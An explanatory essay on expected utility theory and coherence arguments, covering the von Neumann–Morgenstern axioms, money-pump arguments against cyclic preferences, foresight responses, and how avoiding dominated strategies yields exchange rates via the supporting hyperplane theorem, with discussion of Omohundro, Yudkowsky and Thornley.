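# Expected Utility from Avoiding Dominated Strategies, and the Measuring-Stick Problem

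## Preferences, dominated strategies and the expected-utility theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and much of philosophy. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the largest total. Coherence arguments try to justify choosing this way from a much weaker assumption, that a sensible agent does not give up things it wants and get nothing for them. Defenders of these arguments hold that such an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, but critics deny that this follows. A second difficulty, which gets less attention, is that the derivations usually assume a resource that works like money, something the agent always wants more of, and it is not obvious how to tell what that resource is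 for a given agent.

### Preferences and lotteries

The definitions of strict preference and indifference both start from whether an agent likes option X at least as much as option Y. The agent strictly prefers X if it likes X at least as much as Y, but not Y at least as much as X. It is indifferent if it likes each at least as much as the other. Many writers infer these attitudes from behaviour. In *Coherence theorems*, an explanatory article on the website Arbital, an agent prefers one pizza topping to another if it takes the slice with that topping when offered both.

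*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. For someone who cares how they got their money, ten pounds won fairly and ten pounds won by cheating are different outcomes. A lottery, which Gustafsson calls a "prospect", is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. pX + (1 − p)Y denotes a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

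A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes a₁ to aₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is p₁u(a₁) + p₂u(a₂) + … + pₙu(aₙ). In an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a fair coin, giving you an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The expected utility of the offer is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, and both outcomes are better than the apple. If tails gave you only one plum, the expected utility would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. An expected-utility maximiser would still accept, although tails would leave it with less than it had.

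An agent's utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 8 to winning £1,000 and 10 to winning £2,000. A coin flip between nothing and £2,000 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers a sure £1,000, even though both pay £1,000 on average.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the result on which most later discussion rests. It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries whose probabilities are given in advance. There is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and is indifferent where the two are equal, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

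- *Completeness.* For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. Between a week in Norway and a week in Greece, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
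- *Independence.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".
- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y. Someone who prefers two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death, will run some sufficiently tiny risk of death for the second pound.

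Completeness is a substantive assumption, because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. A separate section below covers this possibility.

To see how the proof works, suppose an agent prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to a plum. We give the orange utility 1 and the plum utility 0. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that the agent is indifferent between the apple and a gamble that gives an orange with some probability and a plum otherwise. If that probability is 1/3, the apple gets utility 1/3. Now consider a lottery with a 1/4 chance of an orange and a 3/4 chance of an apple. Independence, together with completeness and transitivity, lets us replace the apple with the gamble that the agent finds equally good. The result is a lottery over oranges and plums in which the chance of an orange is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 =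 1/2, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Any lottery over the three fruits can be reduced in the same way to a chance of an orange, with a plum otherwise, and the agent prefers a bigger chance of an orange to a smaller one. Ranking lotteries by expected utility therefore reproduces the agent's preferences, even if the agent has no numbers in its head and does no sums.

The expected-utility theorem connects two descriptions of an agent, one in terms of axioms and one in terms of a formula. It does not involve trades, losses or opponents, and it does not cover what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom.

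### Dominated strategies

Strategy B dominates strategy A if A is worse than B in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none. Buying a train seat for £40 when the same seat is on sale for £30 is a dominated strategy, at least for someone who would rather keep the £10. If the only fast train costs £40, taking a slower one for £30 is not dominated, because the slower train is cheaper. Losing a bet doesn't show that the bettor followed a dominated strategy, because the bet might have paid off. But a set of bets that loses money however things turn out is dominated by not betting, at least for someone who bets only to make money.

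The agent's own concerns determine what counts as worse, so we can call a strategy dominated without an outside view about what is worth wanting. This is a large part of the criterion's appeal. It is hard to justify criticizing someone for liking onions on pizza, but someone who pays to change toppings and ends up with their original slice has made a mistake by a standard they accept.

This kind of failure has many names in the literature, including exploitation, Dutch books and "shooting yourself in the foot". A money pump is the version with a sequence of offers. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent that violates some supposed requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole sequence of offers beforehand. Otherwise, it might lose only because the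 exploiter knew more.

### The coherence argument and its two versions

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), laid the argument out in steps. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. There are theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
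3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as if they maximised expected utility.

The word "liable" makes the claim weaker than it may seem. As Thornley explained to a commenter, it means only that for every agent that does not fit the formula, there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would follow a dominated strategy. One could object that this situation may never arise, since the agent's only flaw might concern a trivial choice that it will never be offered. Thornley objects instead that even the weak claim is unsupported.

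People in AI safety use this argument to predict that highly capable agents will satisfy the axioms. Philosophers usually use it to argue that rational agents are *required* to satisfy them, which is the conclusion Gustafsson defends. Different evidence bears on the two versions. People constantly break the axioms, but that doesn't count against a theory of how they ought to choose. A highly capable agent that kept breaking an axiom, however, would be a clear counterexample to the prediction. The philosophers' premises aren't enough to support the prediction, which also needs some mechanism that pushes capable agents towards the axioms. For example, even if a philosopher shows that a policy for escaping a money pump is irrational, a capable agent might still use it. One might even expect it to, if the policy saves it from losses.

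### From betting odds to vulnerabilities

The idea that incoherence costs money is older than the theorem. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy observed that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability can accept a set of bets that loses in every case. They were concerned with degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern worked instead with objective chances. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

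Savage's theory, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, begins from conditions that a reader is supposed to find reasonable. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought this too weak a basis for predicting machines, because an AI system that had developed in some complicated way would have no obvious reason to obey a list of axioms. In a talk on 9 September 2007 (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), he said it would be a much stronger argument to show that disobeying the axioms leaves an agent worse off. He had therefore "reformulated" the old arguments in terms of vulnerabilities, which use up the agent's resources (space, time, matter, free energy) with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. He said vulnerabilities arise in three settings: choices with known outcomes, gambles with objective odds such as roulette, and gambles such as horse races, where people reasonably disagree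 about the odds. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities in any of these settings must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

Omohundro also argued in the talk for what became the second premise. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this flaw because the bird's species had not evolved around shiny bumpers. A system able to redesign itself would look for such flaws in advance, in situations it had never met, and would have a reason to remove each one it found. This is a sensible account of the incentive, but it leaves open how far the repairs would go and whether expected-utility maximisation is the only state in which there is nothing left to repair.

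The full derivation is in the appendix to Omohundro's paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he describes the theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", a line that Thornley quotes. Within weeks, he was conflating this new claim with the classical theorem. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* on 24 October, he described vulnerability to "resource loss with no benefit" as the basic content of the classical theorem itself. Others followed him. A LessWrong post on his work, *AI prediction case study 5*, wrongly credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with having demonstrated that any decision process outside the formula "will be exploitable".

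Omohundro's own derivation does not fill the gap. Thornley finds two errors in it. The first is that Omohundro leaves out completeness, and so treats a ranking without loops as if it were transitive and covered every pair. An agent that strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference either way between A and C, has no loop in its preferences, yet its strict preferences are not transitive. The second error is that he leaves out continuity. His treatment of objective odds simplifies a 1987 paper in which, Thornley points out, Green assumes every axiom except independence and claims only "a qualified bolstering" of that one. The first error alone invalidates the derivation, because an agent's preferences must be complete to fit the expected-utility formula. If avoiding losses does not require complete preferences, it does not require maximizing expected utility either.

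Yudkowsky's 2017 essay for Arbital did much to establish the vocabulary of dominated strategies and "coherence theorems". He asserts in the main text that failing to fit the expected-utility formula always corresponds to using dominated strategies, but concedes in a footnote that what he has presented is "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For an actual theorem, he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

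### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley checked the results that AI safety writers had cited and found that none states the first premise. Several do not concern dominance: von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem, a related one by Bolker and Jeffrey, and Cox's theorem, which is about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

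Several readers replied that Thornley had won by definition. Arbital defines a coherence theorem as any theorem on which an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens", and it lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as an example. One commenter compared the post to an essay titled "There are no voting impossibility theorems", whose writer would define the phrase so that nothing qualified and then accuse everyone who had used it of an error. The post's title does invite that response. Thornley answered that people may use the term as they like, but the argument still needs its first premise. If the premise is read narrowly, no cited theorem supports it; if it is read broadly, it may well be true, but the conclusion no longer follows. He seems to be right about this, since a looser definition justifies the phrase "coherence theorem"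 but not the inference.

The same commenter also gave a more substantial reply, finding completeness quite reasonable and challenging Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that did not seem "very dumb". The discussion has to turn to individual axioms in this way because there is no single theorem, only a separate argument for each axiom that violating it leads to a dominated strategy. These arguments have assumptions of their own.

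Gustafsson's book is the most systematic attempt. He finds money pumps that he considers compelling against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. An agent that would not accept any risk of death to gain a second pound may pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Paying the same for both looks odd, but the agent gets something it wants for the penny, so it hasn't followed a dominated strategy. Thornley observes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. The first premise therefore has to be tested step by step, starting with cyclic preferences, where the argument for a sure loss is most direct.

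## Why circular preferences lose money

An agent has cyclic preferences if, for example, it strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People can have such preferences without being obviously confused. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who wants less sugar whenever the taste is the same. She therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), describes a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference to the grass, so it always seems worth it, yet the same people may prefer an untouched lawn to one that has been crossed a thousand times.

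### The standard money pump

Gustafsson retells an example from 1955 in which a dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

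She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less. The dean can repeat these trades, and after ten rounds she will have lost $600.

One of these payments is enough for the argument. Suppose the first two swaps are free and the dean charges $20 for the last one. The candidate ends up with contract A minus $20, or A−, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer, so she has followed a dominated strategy.

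She loses money because she judges each swap as if it were the only choice she would ever make, which decision theorists call *myopic choice*. Choosing a final contract in advance doesn't help much by itself. She might consider all the contracts she could end up with, decide that B is acceptable, and make the first two swaps to get it. When the dean then offers her A− for B, she accepts because by then she can no longer have A for free.

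### How foresight stops the pump

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who saw what was coming would stop trading. We can make this precise with *backward induction*, which means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. The candidate knows all three offers beforehand and starts her reasoning from the last:

- *Third offer, B for A−.* She prefers A− to B, so she would accept.
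- *Second offer, C for B.* If she accepts, she will go on to accept the third offer and end up with A−. If she refuses, she keeps C. She prefers C to A, and so also to A minus $20. She would refuse.
- *First offer, A for C.* If she accepts, she will refuse the second offer and end up with C. If she refuses, she keeps A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

She trades once, stops at C and pays nothing. Her preferences are still cyclic, but the dean has made no money from them.

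Rabinowicz had argued that an agent with foresight can avoid the money pump, but in 1997 he found a version that foresight doesn't stop. It has three rounds, and if the agent refuses an offer, the persistent exploiter repeats it in the next round. In the last round the agent accepts whatever swap is on offer, so she ends up with A− if she enters that round with B, with B if she enters it with C, and with C if she enters it with A. In the second round, if she holds C, swapping leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she swaps. If she still holds A, swapping leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she also swaps. In the first round, therefore, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts, makes all three trades and ends up paying to get back what she started with.

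This argument needs the strong assumption that the candidate would trust her own rationality even after acting irrationally, and it is hard to see why she should. Suppose she thinks that if she accepted the first offer, she would choose badly afterwards and end up with C, whereas if she refused it, she would choose well and end up with B. She prefers B to C, so she should refuse. Accepting would be a mistake, so the bad choices she predicts would all come after a mistake. Her prediction is therefore consistent with her choosing rationally as long as she has made no mistakes, and we would need the stronger assumption to rule it out.

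### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) solved this problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by reversing the order of the offers. The candidate again starts with A. The dean first invites her to pay $20 to keep A. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C. The dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

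| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: A for B | B | C, because she would accept the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay $20 to keep A | A− | B, because she would accept the second offer | Accept |

She pays at once. Refusing all three offers would have left her with A for free, and she knew that from the beginning.

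The Upfront Money Pump does not depend on what she would do after a mistake, because accepting an offer leaves her nothing further to decide. Suppose it is rational for her to refuse the first offer. She then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, so she is still rational and still trusts herself to be rational as long as she makes none. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second offer. Then she expects to choose rationally at the third and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer isn't rational, and she would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore gets her B when she could have had A−, which she prefers, so that refusal isn't rational either. We have assumed only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has made no mistakes.

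The same proof doesn't work for repeated offers. To show that refusing Rabinowicz's first offer is irrational, we would have to know that accepting it leads to A−. But the agent has more choices to make after accepting, and if accepting were irrational, we couldn't be sure what the agent would choose later.

The loss can be large. If the candidate would always keep her preference when the preferred option costs one cent more, the exploiter can plan a long series of offers that goes round the cycle, with the price falling by a cent each time. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, and the same reasoning shows that she should take it. The construction also works for cycles of any length. Gustafsson (2024) notes in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* that some philosophers were still presenting foresight as an answer to money pumps in 2020 and 2022.

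The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes another defence, which he calls self-regulation. The agent avoids, where it can, any move that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list at the start. The candidate would not pick A− from a list that also contained A, so she refuses to pay the dean. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still shows that her refusal is irrational. Ahmed answers that she keeps her money anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether her preferences are rational, but it does matter for predicting what capable agents will do.

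But Gustafsson has also designed a pump for self-regulating agents. Suppose the candidate holds a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each contract. The exploiter first asks for a small fee to leave her alone with the ticket. If she refuses, the draw takes place, and he offers to replace whichever contract she got with the one she prefers to it, for a larger fee. She would accept in every case. So refusing the first offer also leaves her with an equal chance of each contract, minus the larger fee. Since accepting and refusing the first offer both lead to something worse than the original ticket, self-regulation can't rule out either, and she pays the small fee. An agent could still escape by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, a policy considered in a later section.

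### The small-cost assumption

All of these pumps assume that if an agent strictly prefers one thing to another, it would give up something, perhaps very little, to get the thing it prefers. Gustafsson calls this *Unidimensional Continuity of Preference*. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer some soured version of X to Y, where a soured version is worse in one respect that the agent cares about and otherwise the same. This lets us infer that the candidate, who prefers A to B, also prefers A− to B. The assumption is about amounts of some good, and it is separate from the continuity axiom, which is about probabilities.

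Without it, the pump may extract nothing. Suppose an agent uses its ranking of the contracts only to break ties between offers that are equal in every other respect it cares about. It prefers A to B, but it doesn't prefer A minus a cent to B. It will go round the standard pump's cycle for free but refuse the first trade that carries a charge. In the Upfront Money Pump, it will decline to pay and end up with B. Although it prefers A and could have had it, B isn't A with something taken away, so the agent has not followed a dominated strategy.

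In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses a cycle of pizza toppings as his example and allows that someone might not pay even a penny for the topping they prefer. He tells the reader to imagine a stronger preference instead, such as not having one's house burned down. This works as an illustration, but it doesn't cover cycles of weak preferences. Gustafsson has a better answer for a preference worth less than the smallest coin. The exploiter can ask for a small *chance* of a payment, so he makes money only some of the time but still risks nothing. That doesn't help with the agent that uses such preferences only to break ties, if it also minds the chance of losing a coin. One has to either deny that such an agent's preferences are rational or accept that the argument doesn't apply to them.

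*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical blog post, observes that the small-cost assumption lets Gustafsson do mostly without money. He doesn't need a single currency that every agent values, but for each preference he does need something that the agent would rather not lose and that comes in small enough amounts.

### Do the losses matter if nobody offers such trades?

An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even without an exploiter, so the argument still applies even though deans do not usually sell contracts in this way. In an example of Omohundro's that Yudkowsky repeats, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so spends a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky adds that nobody else gains the time this person wastes.

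This reply works best against a shortsighted agent. A passenger who used backward induction could stop in a city she preferred to the one she started from, just as the candidate stopped at C. A farsighted agent loses only if her options come in an unusual order, with a chance to pay before the alternatives appear. Gustafsson accepts this and says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. He relies instead on the principle that being rational is not a matter of luck, so if a set of preferences would force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences in any situation. This principle doesn't help predict how capable agents will behave, and the taxi example supports only the prediction that they will either drop their cyclic preferences or learn to look ahead.

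If we offer the candidate A, B and C together, instead of through a sequence of trades, she may still have a stable choice. Compared in pairs, there is always another option she prefers to the one she takes, but Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that we can't assume these preferences carry over to a choice among three. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the agent can still regard some of the options as worth choosing when all of them are available. For example, if she ranks the options by the number of respects in which one beats another, she might find all three equally acceptable. The pump with repeated offers works even on agents whose cycles are benign.

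### Is the first payment a mistake?

Paying the dean $20 at the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump looks sensible. The candidate knows that if she refuses, she will end up with B, and she would rather have A minus $20. She can't get A for free, because she can't make herself refuse the later offers. Several philosophers have concluded that paying is not a sign of irrationality.

Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given her preferences, but says he is criticizing the preferences themselves. They are the reason she can't secure A. Suppose she preferred A to C, and her other preferences, the dean, the contracts and the offers stayed the same. She would then keep A at the third offer. Knowing this, she would also keep A at the second offer, because she prefers it to B. She would therefore have no reason to pay at the first offer, and would get A for free.

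In 2000, Rabinowicz thought his own pump showed that agents with cyclic preferences were exploitable, but not that they were irrational. He compared them to people who expect their beliefs to change in ways their present beliefs don't support, and who are also open to a sure loss from a persistent bookmaker. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their 2020 paper. The comparison seems weaker than it looks, because those people's present beliefs conflict with their later ones, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every offer, and these alone are enough to make her pay.

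### From no cycles to a ranking

Ruling out cycles of strict preference is not enough to give us a ranking. Mongin (2012) stresses in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump doesn't address other failures of transitivity. Suppose a second coffee drinker, who cares only about taste, is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one. He has no cycle of strict preferences, and the basic Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on him because he can refuse a swap between cups he likes equally.

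We can still find a cycle if we assume that any cost, however small, breaks an indifference. Suppose he prefers three lumps for 3p to one lump for free. He likes two lumps as much as three, so he prefers two lumps for 1p to three lumps for 3p. He likes one lump as much as two, so he prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 1p. These preferences form a strict cycle, which an exploiter can use to take his money. The method works for every intransitive pattern in which the agent either prefers one option in each pair or is indifferent between them. Pairs that the agent can't rank at all need a separate argument.

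If the agent can rank every pair and has no cycles of either kind, we can put any finite list of outcomes in order from best to worst, with ties where it is indifferent. We can then give each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. Economists call these numbers *ordinal* utilities, because only their order means anything. The argument doesn't settle what the order should be. Yudkowsky counts six ways to rank three pizza toppings without ties, and someone with any of the six will avoid paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping they started with.

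The numbers also don't measure how much more the agent likes one outcome than another. If it prefers A to B and B to C, we can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1, and both sets describe its ranking equally well. But they differ when we ask whether the agent would give up B for a coin flip between A and C. The coin flip averages 2 with the first set, the same as B, and 500.5 with the second. The ranking gives us no reason to use one set rather than the other.

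## From undominated trade-offs to exchange rates

We can learn more from how an agent spends its resources than from its ranking alone. If it divides a limited budget among several things it wants and wastes nothing, we can often work out the rate at which it trades one for another. This step does not involve gambles or probabilities.

### A price for a life

Yudkowsky's main example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a hospital administrator called Robert, taken from a psychology experiment published in 2000. The experimenters told participants that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

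But the other uses of the money may also save lives. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert has $100 million, wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money. The transplant would save one life for $1,000,000. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save a hundred.

Suppose the hospital has only two departments. Surgery saves one life for every $1,000,000 it spends, and the emergency room saves one for every $200,000. Moving $1,000,000 from surgery to the emergency room would save five more people there and one fewer in surgery, so four more people would live at no extra expense. Robert's original budget was therefore a dominated strategy. He can make a similar improvement whenever he is paying more to save a life in one place than he would have to pay in another. Once he has made every such improvement,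 some price per life separates what he funds from what he doesn't. If that price is $500,000, he funds everything that saves lives for less than $500,000 each and nothing that costs more.

The price reflects what else Robert's last dollar could have done. It isn't what a life is worth to him in money, because he doesn't want money. With a bigger budget, he would get further down his list of options and the price would rise, although he would care about lives as much as before.

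Robert may never have thought of a price for a life. Perhaps he thinks it taboo to set one, and just rearranges the budget until he can't find a way to save more lives. His choices may also fit a range of prices. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well.

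Large, indivisible options are a more serious problem. Robert can't fund a $200 million programme from a $100 million budget, even if it would save 100,000 lives at $2,000 each. Yudkowsky therefore restricts the claim about a cut-off price to options that are small enough, and adds that Robert will still buy the best options he can afford. But even this can fail. Suppose Robert has $10 million left and three options. One costs $6 million and saves 15 lives, and the other two cost $5 million and save 10 lives each. He should buy the two $5 million options, which save 20 lives at $500,000 each, and reject the $6 million option, even though he could afford it and it saves lives at $400,000 each. He can't save more lives with the money, but no cut-off price per life separates the options he buys from the one he rejects.

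### Trading several goods

Robert's budget was easy to judge because he wanted only one thing. If he values a ten-year-old's life five times as much as a seventy-year-old's, we can't compare two budgets just by counting the lives they save. Yudkowsky switches to fruit to show that some choices are still clearly wasteful. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

| Trade | What she has afterwards | Value of an orange that would justify the trade |
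|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 apples, 3 oranges | At least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 apples, 2 oranges | At most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 apples, 1 orange | At most 3 apples |

She ends up with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges. As long as she wants apples, she would have done better not to trade, however much she likes oranges. No exchange rate justifies all three trades, since an orange would have to be worth at least 4 apples and at most 2.

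A fixed exchange rate would have protected Alice. If she values an orange at, say, 3 apples and refuses any trade that loses value at that rate, the total value of her fruit never falls. She therefore can't end up with less of one fruit and no more of the other, because that would be worth less than what she started with.

The same method works with more kinds of fruit. Suppose Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1. She will trade 4 strawberries for a plum, because she gives up the equivalent of 0.4 apples and gets 0.5. She won't trade 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple, because she would give up the equivalent of 4 apples and get 3. We can now express everything in a common unit, which Yudkowsky calls a "utilon". If an apple is worth 1 utilon, an orange is worth 2 and a plum 0.5. These are the utilities used in the fruit gamble near the beginning.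 Utility in this sense is a unit of account, and Alice doesn't have to want it in addition to the fruit. She could just as well measure everything in apples, or in the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds.

### The geometry behind the rates

A fixed rate prevents waste, but the argument for expected utility depends on the converse, that an agent which wastes nothing must act as if it had a fixed rate. This holds if the set of options is *convex*, meaning that whenever two options are available, so is every mixture of them. For example, if Alice can grow 10 apples or 10 oranges on her land, and can divide the land however she likes with proportional results, she can also grow 5 of each.

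We can write an option as a list of amounts, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each good. If x belongs to a convex set and no option in the set dominates it, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ

for every option y in the set. This is a consequence of the *supporting hyperplane theorem*. The weights act as prices, and x is worth at least as much as anything else available at those prices.

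We can see why on a graph with apples on the horizontal axis and oranges on the vertical axis. The options available to Alice form a region with no dents, because the set is convex. The region above and to the right of the point she chooses contains every combination with more apples *and* more oranges. None of these is available, because any of them would dominate her choice. Since the two regions don't overlap and neither has a dent, we can draw a straight line between them. The line passes through her chosen point, because both regions come right up to it.

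The line can't slope upwards, since it would then cut through the region of better combinations, so it must slope downwards or be horizontal or vertical. If it falls by one orange for every two apples, then all the points on it are worth the same at a rate of two apples per orange. Everything Alice can have lies on or below the line, so nothing available is worth more than what she chose. With three goods the line becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane, which "supports" the shape by touching it without cutting into it. The same geometry applies if the axes show what she gets in different possible states of the world, and the weights then act as probabilities.

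The exchange rate depends on which point Alice chooses. Suppose she has a different garden, where the square of the number of apples plus the square of the number of oranges can be at most 100. Fractions of a fruit count. If she chooses 6 apples and 8 oranges, the weights on apples and oranges are in the ratio 6 to 8, so an orange is worth about 1.33 apples. If she chooses 8 apples and 6 oranges, an orange is worth 0.75 apples. Neither choice is wasteful, so avoiding waste does not determine which she should prefer.

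### Goods with a weight of zero

The theorem allows some weights to be zero, in which case there may be no exchange rate in the ordinary sense. Suppose Alice grows 10 apples and no oranges in the same garden. No other option gives her as many apples, so her choice is undominated. But she could have had about one orange by giving up only a twentieth of an apple, and for a smaller fraction of an orange she would have given up even less apple per orange. If oranges had any positive weight, however small, some swap of this kind would have increased the total. Their weight must therefore be zero, even though Alice may well want oranges when she can have them without giving up any apples.

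Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) work out the exact relationship between weights and undominated options in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. They study how to divide welfare among people, but the mathematics is the same. If every weight is positive, the option with the largest weighted total is always undominated, but this method misses some undominated options, such as Alice's 10 apples. If some weights can be zero, the method finds every undominated option but also includes dominated ones. For example, with a zero weight on oranges, 10 apples and 3 oranges score the same as 10 apples and 5 oranges.

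Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. They find the options that maximise one weighted sum, then use new weights to choose among those that tied, and continue until a last round in which every weight is positive. In a closed convex set, an option is undominated if and only if it survives some sequence of this kind. The published version of the paper, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (2024), adds that one round is enough if the weights can include infinitely small positive numbers.

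So an agent can give one good absolute priority without following a dominated strategy. If Alice would never give up any part of an apple for any number of oranges, no ordinary positive number expresses what an orange is worth to her in apples. But if her options are all the mixtures of some finite list, every undominated choice is optimal under some positive weights on apples and oranges, so she will look as if she had an ordinary exchange rate.

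### Options that cannot be mixed

Now suppose Alice's only options are 10 apples, 10 oranges, or 4 of each. The mixed basket is undominated, because each alternative has fewer of one fruit. But no choice of weights makes it worth the most. If an apple has weight a and an orange weight b, the mixed basket is worth 4a + 4b. The other two are worth 10a and 10b, which average 5a + 5b, so at least one of them is worth more than the mixed basket. On the graph, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

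Alice's original trades contain a similar case. Suppose she is offered only the first two, each all-or-nothing, and accepts both, ending up with 2 apples and 2 oranges. She could instead have had 8 apples and 1 orange, 3 oranges, or 10 apples, none of which dominates what she has. Yet no single exchange rate justifies her choice, because an orange would have to be worth at least 6 apples for her to prefer it to 8 apples and 1 orange, and at most 2 apples for her to prefer it to 3 oranges. Yudkowsky claims that when no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them to get strictly more fruit. This holds here only if she can split the first deal. She could then have bought one orange for 4 apples and declined the second trade, leaving her with 4 apples and 2 oranges, which dominates 2 of each.

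Choosing 4 of each can be sensible. Someone making fruit salad might score a basket by multiplying the number of apples by the number of oranges, which gives 16 for the mixed basket and 0 for the others. This person has a consistent ranking and a utility function, but the function doesn't assign each fruit a fixed value and add up the values. The lack of an exchange rate is therefore not evidence of incoherence.

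If mixtures are allowed, 4 apples and 4 oranges is a dominated option, because an equal mixture of the 10-apple and 10-orange options gives 5 of each. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) proves general theorems of this kind for finite lists of options. Applied to the fruit, they imply that if an option doesn't have the highest total under any set of weights, some mixture of the other options dominates it, even if no single option does.

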